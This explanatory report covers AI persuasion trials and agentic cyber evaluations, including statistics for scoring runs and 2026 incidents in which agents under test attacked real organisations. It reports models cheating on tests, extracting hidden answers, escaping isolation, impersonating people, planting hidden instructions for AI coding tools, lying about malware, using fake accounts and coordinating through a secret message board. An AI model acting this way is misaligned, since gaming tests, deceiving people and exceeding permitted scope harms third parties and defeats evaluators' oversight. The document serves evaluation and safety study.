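A text-only trial of persuasion can cover the whole path from the model to its effect without a laboratory, because the effect comes from a person reading the words. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AISI, to which several of the researchers belong, supported the work.

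In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then randomly matched them with an AI or a human persuader for a typed conversation, usually for about 14 minutes, without telling them which it was. Afterwards they rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A persuader's effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the ratings people gave after talking to that persuader and the control group's ratings.

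All groups of human persuaders except the random online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the topics themselves, and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
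| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while its other leads are based on its average over all three experiments. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and could see how it would have responded at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

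The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers then held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The claims didn't have to be true, and people were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of them were false.

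The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, a difference of about 15 pence per person.

These estimates are far more precise than those from the laboratory, partly because more people took part and partly because each conversation gives a reading on a 100-point scale. Every participant therefore adds information, whereas the laboratory trial's main result is based on nine successes.

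Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers surveyed the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. These results fall well short of showing that AI can permanently change a population's politics with one conversation per person.

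The results support the narrower claim that several leading models can be more persuasive than skilled strangers in typed conversation. But the participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and might be easier to persuade than people who would never start such a chat. Friends, or people speaking face to face, might also do better than the persuaders in the study. Because the researchers instructed the models to persuade, the study measures how well they can do it, not how likely they are to try without being told to.

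### Risks of the text, and how to handle it

In a text-only test, the model can't break into anyone's computer, and the most obvious risk is in the transcripts. If a specialist spends a week drawing hazardous answers out of a model and correcting them, the record may be more useful to an attacker than the model is. Evaluators should keep raw transcripts in restricted storage, score them there, and release only the scores. AISI's policy forbids sharing transcripts with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that their transcripts often contain personal data, and that someone could use transcripts labelled with how persuasive they were to train a more persuasive model. They published 24 example conversations and the measurements from the rest, which is enough for others to check the statistics.

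The questions need the same treatment as the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes three tiers of reporting for biological evaluations. Harmless example questions should be public so that outsiders can judge the test, while examples containing hazardous information should appear only in the second and third tiers, which are for restricted audiences. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of publishing, and published only after the board approved.

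Another risk is that a tester misuses the model. Someone with a helpful-only model and a legitimate reason to ask it dangerous questions is unusually well placed to do harm, and participants in an uplift trial might learn something dangerous. Evaluators should therefore give each person an individual account, log every request, and design the test so that nobody has to learn a complete dangerous skill. Hong and colleagues allowed access only on study computers during sessions, and monitored how participants used them. They also used harmless materials and chose five tasks that wouldn't produce anything dangerous even if a participant completed them all. Because the tasks didn't form a whole project, the test was less realistic and couldn't show whether anyone could carry one out.

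A test may also reveal how to get around a model's safeguards. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused, despite the safeguards. The public ought to know that figure, but publishing the prompts that worked would help attackers. Evaluators should tell the developer first and withhold those prompts at least until the developer has fixed the problem. Whether to name the model is harder to decide. The Frontier Model Forum recommends naming it if the results wouldn't significantly increase biological risk, or if the model is already public, since outside security experts can then help to fix the weakness. An older paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), suggests reporting only that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and setting the threshold high enough that the report reveals little detail. Leaving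 out detail makes the result harder to check, so another trusted evaluator should see the full version.

The last risk is false reassurance, when people use the model badly and the evaluator concludes that it is harmless. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although much laboratory work depends on what things look like. But using the models more didn't predict success in growing cells, so poor use may not explain the result. Zhang and colleagues provide clearer evidence, because models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. In those cases the novices made the result worse, and other people with practice or a better interface might not.

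For this reason, evaluators should run the model alone on any part of the task that it can do in text, and include a group with serious training in using it. If either does much better than the novices, the novices' result underestimates the danger. Evaluators should also decide before the trial how much uplift would worry them, and compare that figure with the top of the interval. If a doubling would be unacceptable, an interval that reaches 2.62 doesn't rule out that danger, even if the novices in the trial did slightly worse with the model.

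## Running an agentic test: tools, budgets, repeated runs and scoring

An evaluator running an agentic test has to build a task and an environment for the agent to work in, then choose the scaffold, the tools, the budget, the number of runs, the human baseline and the scoring rules. Each of these choices can raise or lower the measured ability, sometimes by more than the difference between two generations of models.

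### "The Last Ones"

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", a well-documented example, simulates an attack on a company network with four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 computers. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent surveys the network, exploits weaknesses, steals credentials, moves from machine to machine and takes apart compiled software to see how it works.

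In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones", according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to solve AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

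AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as admitting that models solved it the first time AISI used it. Evaluators can't tell which of two models is better from a test that both always pass.

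### The task and its permitted scope

The evaluator first writes down the goal, where the agent starts, which systems it may attack and what it must not do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, where the goal was to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the company's research network. The agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and had no login details for the network. A goal like this is easy to score, since the agent either has the hash or doesn't. But a real attacker would usually want more than a hash, so success shows only part of an attack.

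A mistake in the starting point can change what the test measures. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the agents fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had meant to test an attack from outside the network but instead tested one from inside. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test both starting positions separately.

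Leaving out defenders also makes the task easier. "The Last Ones" has no security team and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent doesn't need to avoid detection. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already given it access. Zero Energy had software on its computers to detect attacks, but nobody to respond. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.

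AISI described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' underlying ability, since more tokens or a better scaffold might have helped them. But the results shouldn't be read as a floor on their chances against a real company, because the agents were given an easier start and faced no defenders.

The evaluator should define the permitted scope as carefully as the goal. In a hacking test, the model is meant to break some rules, so without a written boundary the evaluator can't distinguish an ingenious solution from a forbidden one. Writing the boundary down doesn't enforce it, as was clear when agents acted against real organisations in July 2026. The evaluator should also check that the task can be solved within the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that a setup error had made impossible. The model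 kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI would have seen an ordinary failure if it had looked only at the score.

### The scaffold and the tools

For "The Last Ones", AISI used a standard ReAct-style agent, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls. The agent had the Kali Linux tools and some additional hacking software. Its scaffold used context compaction, which replaces older parts of a run's record with a summary when the record grows too long for the model to read at once. This allows a run to go on for many hours, but a poor summary might drop a password that the agent found early and needs later.

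A simple scaffold makes it easier to compare models, because none of them gets special help. But it also understates what they can do, as AISI acknowledges about its tests of shorter cyber tasks. Before claiming that a model can't carry out an attack, an evaluator should therefore look for a scaffold that suits the model. Developers can help. For METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a setup guide for Codex, its own coding agent (METR, 2026).

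Missing or faulty tools lower the score too. An agent without software for taking apart compiled programs may fail at a step it could otherwise complete. In *How Far Behind the Frontier*, AISI also found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's shorter hacking tasks, but a few repeat attempts got around the refusals. An evaluator who tried each task only once would have recorded some of those refusals as inability.

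### The token and time budget

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers charge for their models by the token. Evaluators cap the tokens, turns, time or money that an agent can spend on a run. AISI explains that these caps used to matter little, because older models soon got stuck and usually still failed with a bigger budget.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, it would have scored 0 out of 10 instead of 3.

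A token cap affects long tasks most. By AISI's rule of thumb, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. "The Last Ones" roughly fits this, since 30 million tokens for 20 human hours is 1.5 million per hour. When an agent with a small budget fails at the longest tasks in a set, it may simply have run out of tokens.

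An evaluator can use the token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. For example, 100 million tokens would allow one full-length run of "The Last Ones" or ten runs of 10 million tokens each. Based on the evidence so far, all ten short runs would fail. Many short attempts would work better on a task that needs only a few thousand tokens but also some luck.

More tokens don't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program to see whether it crashes.

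Time limits can mislead in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, according to Help Net Security. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half of its runs and looked much weaker than its successor, although both solved the range every time they were allowed to finish. (The Jakarta Post gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which is presumably its fastest run. Evaluators should say whether a figure is the best or the median.)

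Long runs have become cheap enough that cost often doesn't justify a low cap. In AISI's comparison of open and closed models, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The median cost of solving Zero Energy was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI recommends reporting a curve of results at several budgets instead of a single score. If the curve has levelled off, the evaluator has some reason to think she has found the limit of that model with that scaffold. If it is still rising at the budget cap, her score is only a lower bound on what they can do.

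### What ten runs can establish

An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same task and settings, so evaluators repeat the test. But ten runs give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed.

Suppose the true success rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. To find the 95% interval for 3 successes in 10, the evaluator looks for the lowest and highest values of p that would not make that result too surprising. If p were 6.7%, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were 65.2%, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 7% to about 65%.

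Here are the intervals for AISI's main results, calculated in the same way:

| Model and range | Runs solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
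| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Successes doubled from 3 to 6, but the intervals overlap a great deal. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Those 20 runs don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, though it may well be, particularly as it also solved Cooling Tower.

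A score of zero doesn't show that an agent can't do the task. If an agent fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, the value of p for which (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05. This is a one-sided 95% bound, because the evaluator only wants to know how high the rate could be. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average would fail all ten about 35% of the time. With five runs, which is how many AISI gave some older models at the full 100 million tokens, the bound after five failures rises to 45%. A much lower success rate would be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times.

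To show with the same confidence that an agent succeeds less than 1% of the time, the evaluator needs 299 failures in a row. At $85 per run, this would cost about $25,000. A government or a large developer could afford that for one important task but not for every task in a suite.

She can also learn more from each run by giving credit for partial progress. An agent that reaches step 30 of the 32 in "The Last Ones" and one that stops at step 3 both fail, but counting steps separates them. The steps aren't independent tests, though, because an agent that can't get past step 11 never attempts the rest. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

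Evaluators should restore the range to the same starting state before every run, because any stolen passwords or open back doors left by an earlier agent make the next agent's task easier. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target.

Evaluators should also decide in advance what kinds of runs to exclude. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, and AISI excluded that run, which seems fair. But an evaluator who looks at the results first may find excuses to exclude runs she dislikes. Stopping as soon as the agent succeeds also makes the success rate misleading, because the last run is then always a success. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are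 precise enough.

As with question sets, extra runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. AISI treats its comparisons on ranges as weaker evidence than those on its 70 shorter tasks, because it has only a few ranges.

Evaluators also have to choose how to combine the results from different tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of challenges, and that the model solved 20 of 22 at least once on another. The second figure rises with the number of attempts, as in the ten-step example earlier. "At least once" is the right measure if a single success would be a disaster and failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. The average is better if a failure would alert the defenders.

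### Human baselines and time horizons

Evaluators estimate how long a task would take a skilled person, because a success rate doesn't show how hard the task was. They use this estimate to describe a model's ability.

METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to an entire day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

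P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

Suppose h is 11.3 hours and k is 1 (an invented value). The model would succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks, and would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 2.8 hours or less. A 50% horizon of 11 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably finish a day's work. The horizon also isn't how long the agent runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. An agent might finish an 11-hour task in 40 minutes, or take two days.

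AISI uses a similar measure for hacking, with an 80% success rate. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. This figure depends on the budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI kept low so that it could compare new models with old ones. At 50 million tokens, the estimate for the best models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AI also seems to be improving faster with the larger budget, as the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper.

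The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Different experts would have been faster or slower. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. If the times for the long tasks are twice what they should be, the longest horizons will be too long by a similar factor.

Tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for models. On Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled "hard" but only 30% of those labelled "medium".

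Horizon estimates also become unreliable when a model can complete even the longest tasks in the test, because locating the point at which it succeeds half the time requires tasks that it often fails. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the low token cap, so AISI could tell that its horizon was long but could not estimate its length. METR's intervals were wide even before models reached this point. Its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

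### How to score a run in which the model cheated

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct agent. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

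METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). The estimate was over 270 hours when METR counted the cheating runs as successes, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them. METR considers none of these figures robust.

Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly three times and gets the right answer by cheating five times.

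- If cheating counts as failure, the score is 2 out of 10, or 20%.
- If cheating counts as success, the score is 7 out of 10, or 70%.
- If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the score is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

Without cheating, the agent might have failed or solved all five of the runs in which it cheated, so its honest score could have been anything from 20% to 70%. Discarding those runs assumes that the agent would have done about as well in them as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding runs also removes data where it is scarcest, and left METR with none for several of its most informative long tasks.

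Scoring cheating as failure is a sensible default for measuring whether a model can do the work it was given. But it can make a dangerous model look weak, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is itself a hacking skill. It is best to fix the flaw and run the task again. If there isn't time, evaluators should publish all three figures, as METR did.

METR had no usable measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. The conclusion may be right, but relying on the developer's scores makes the outside test less independent.

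GPT-5.6 Sol isn't unusual in trying to cheat. All five models in AISI's study of its cyber tests tried to cheat in some runs, though AISI hadn't prompted them to. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, some attacked machines that weren't the target, and some probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat more often. AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more than its capability.

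These are rates of attempted cheating. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its scores. This gives some assurance, but a successful cheat that nobody noticed would be recorded as a success, just as an honest solution would.

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task also influence how often a model cheats. Evaluators should therefore publish the rules they gave the model along with the number of times it broke them.

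### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the record of what an agent wrote and did during a run. Evaluators need to read transcripts of failures as well as successes. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use, both of which an overall pass rate hides.

Transcripts can also correct a wrong explanation of a failure. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on industrial equipment, because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers on the network. AISI therefore learned little about its industrial skills, but someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. When an agent stalls on "The Last Ones", the step count alone doesn't show whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

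The transcript of a single run can fill dozens of pages, and few institutes have the staff to read thousands of transcripts closely. AISI uses a second language model to flag suspicious runs. It checked this monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and warns that the monitor may still miss some cases. AISI has also released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help people analyse transcripts and check their conclusions against them.

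Evaluators can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works, is more useful but incomplete. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for those actions. In other runs, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Reasoning like this can help an evaluator tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate breach, and may reveal that the model has recognised the test. The evaluator still needs the record of actions to know what the model did.

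Evaluators need both the full action logs and the reasoning text. The action log should include every command and its result, the time, the tokens used, everything the agent submitted and the environment's starting state. Evaluators who run their own scaffold can record most of this themselves. If the developer runs the agent, or supplies tools that run on its servers, they depend on the developer for those records.

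The reasoning text comes from the developer in either case. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating.

An evaluator who receives only a score can't correct any of these problems. In the invented example, she would see "7 out of 10" and couldn't tell that five of the seven were cheats. The testing agreement should give her the records of every run, including failed runs and runs left out of the score.

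## When agents under test acted on real organisations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during hacking tests. Of the three, only AISI was acting as an outside evaluator. OpenAI tested its own models on its own systems, and Anthropic tested its models in an environment that Irregular had built.

### AISI's test in July

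AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times across a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. It gave the agents open internet access, partly to let them download tools, so they didn't have to escape from a sandbox to get online. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. None of the agents tried to break into AISI's other systems, but AISI hadn't expected any of them to approach real people.

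In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 chose a public open-source project, apparently because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to the task, and proposed a malicious change to its code. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical report on what followed. The agent emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. When another user warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to vouch for the code. In its reasoning, it planned to delay that account's comment by a few minutes so that the comment would look independent. A human maintainer rejected the change. The episode lasted about 34 hours.

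One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

On the morning of 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, monitoring alerted AISI's security team to unusual data leaving a test system. The staff running the evaluation began checking within minutes and found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted.

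AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A suspicious member of the public ran the malicious code in an isolated environment meant for examining such code, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. AISI admits that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that no technical barrier would have stopped them if people had been less cautious.

In all, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were alike and independent, but they were neither:

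| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would take such actions in another test, which AISI says it can't yet estimate.

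### Four incidents in Irregular's environment

Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total.

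All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular built the environment and Anthropic wrote the instructions, which told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models ran without the filters Anthropic puts on its public products, though they still had their safety training.

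The review missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Its follow-up, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), appeared on 9 September and covers all four incidents:

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise, besides the open connection | What the agent did to outsiders | How it ended |
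|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of another party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information | The agent used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Took login details and user records from the real company, and in one run apparently deleted a user's account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
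| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing else that Anthropic has confirmed | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Unreleased research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |

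The agents worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It notified Irregular and the first three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it initially reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

*Inside AISIs AI Cyber Evaluation Incident* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar case in early August, in which a misconfigured test let one of its models attack a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described an incident involving Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. The Irregular incident was probably the one Blake describes.

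Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes Irregular's response that more capable models need more carefully controlled test environments. Irregular also promised a white paper. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

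In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they got past the controls during an internal hacking evaluation. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were running with reduced safeguards.

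Fortune (2026), in an account based on Hugging Face's investigation, reports that the agents were looking for material that would help them pass a benchmark called ExploitGym. A Hugging Face employee who helped write up the investigation thought the agent was somewhat cautiously exploring what it could do and wasn't trying to break anything.

ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the agents also reached customer environments on other AI infrastructure services. Dubach mentions limited use of four accounts on outside services.

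OpenAI could have noticed the behaviour much earlier, since it emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, says the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. OpenAI found out that its agents were behind the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

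METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents used a secret message board to work together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. For the earlier months, when the company might have prevented the attack, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

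### Faulty set-ups

Anthropic's incidents give the clearest evidence that the set-up was to blame. The company believes none of them would have happened if Irregular's environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. In two of them, the agent had also lost its target and had no legitimate way to finish. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up, failed because of a fault in Anthropic's own software, and tried seven more times.

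To find out what had influenced the agents, Anthropic restarted them from points in the recorded runs, often after editing the text they would see. In one test, Anthropic gave the research model a way to abandon a broken task without penalty. The model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

In AISI's test, the internet connection worked as intended, but in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt gave the agent the wrong instructions, and it concluded that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. AISI thinks that models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

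The set-up explains less of what happened in the Hugging Face case than in the others, because OpenAI did try to isolate its agents. Its controls were too weak to contain them, but that doesn't explain why the agents tried to get past the controls.

### Unclear scope

AISI hadn't told its agents to stay away from real people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Anthropic's instructions didn't specify which systems the agents could attack, either.

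Replays of the Opus 4.7 run suggest that clearer limits would have helped. The model already recognised that the company was real. Asked about this at various points, it said so 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation to be there. (When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it always conceded that nobody had.) The researchers then changed what the model saw and counted how often it went on to act against the company:

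| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The 69% includes many cases in which the model only read pages or data. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a plain prohibition stopped the model completely.

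Instructions quickly lost their effect on Mythos 5. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. The original run contained nearly 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the beginning might have done little. But the researchers added these reminders when the model was already close to doing harm, and a clear limit at the start might have kept it from choosing that plan.

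### The models' own tendencies

Anthropic changed its mind about how much the models were to blame. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now thinks they reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly.

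The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had treated only about 1% of them that way.

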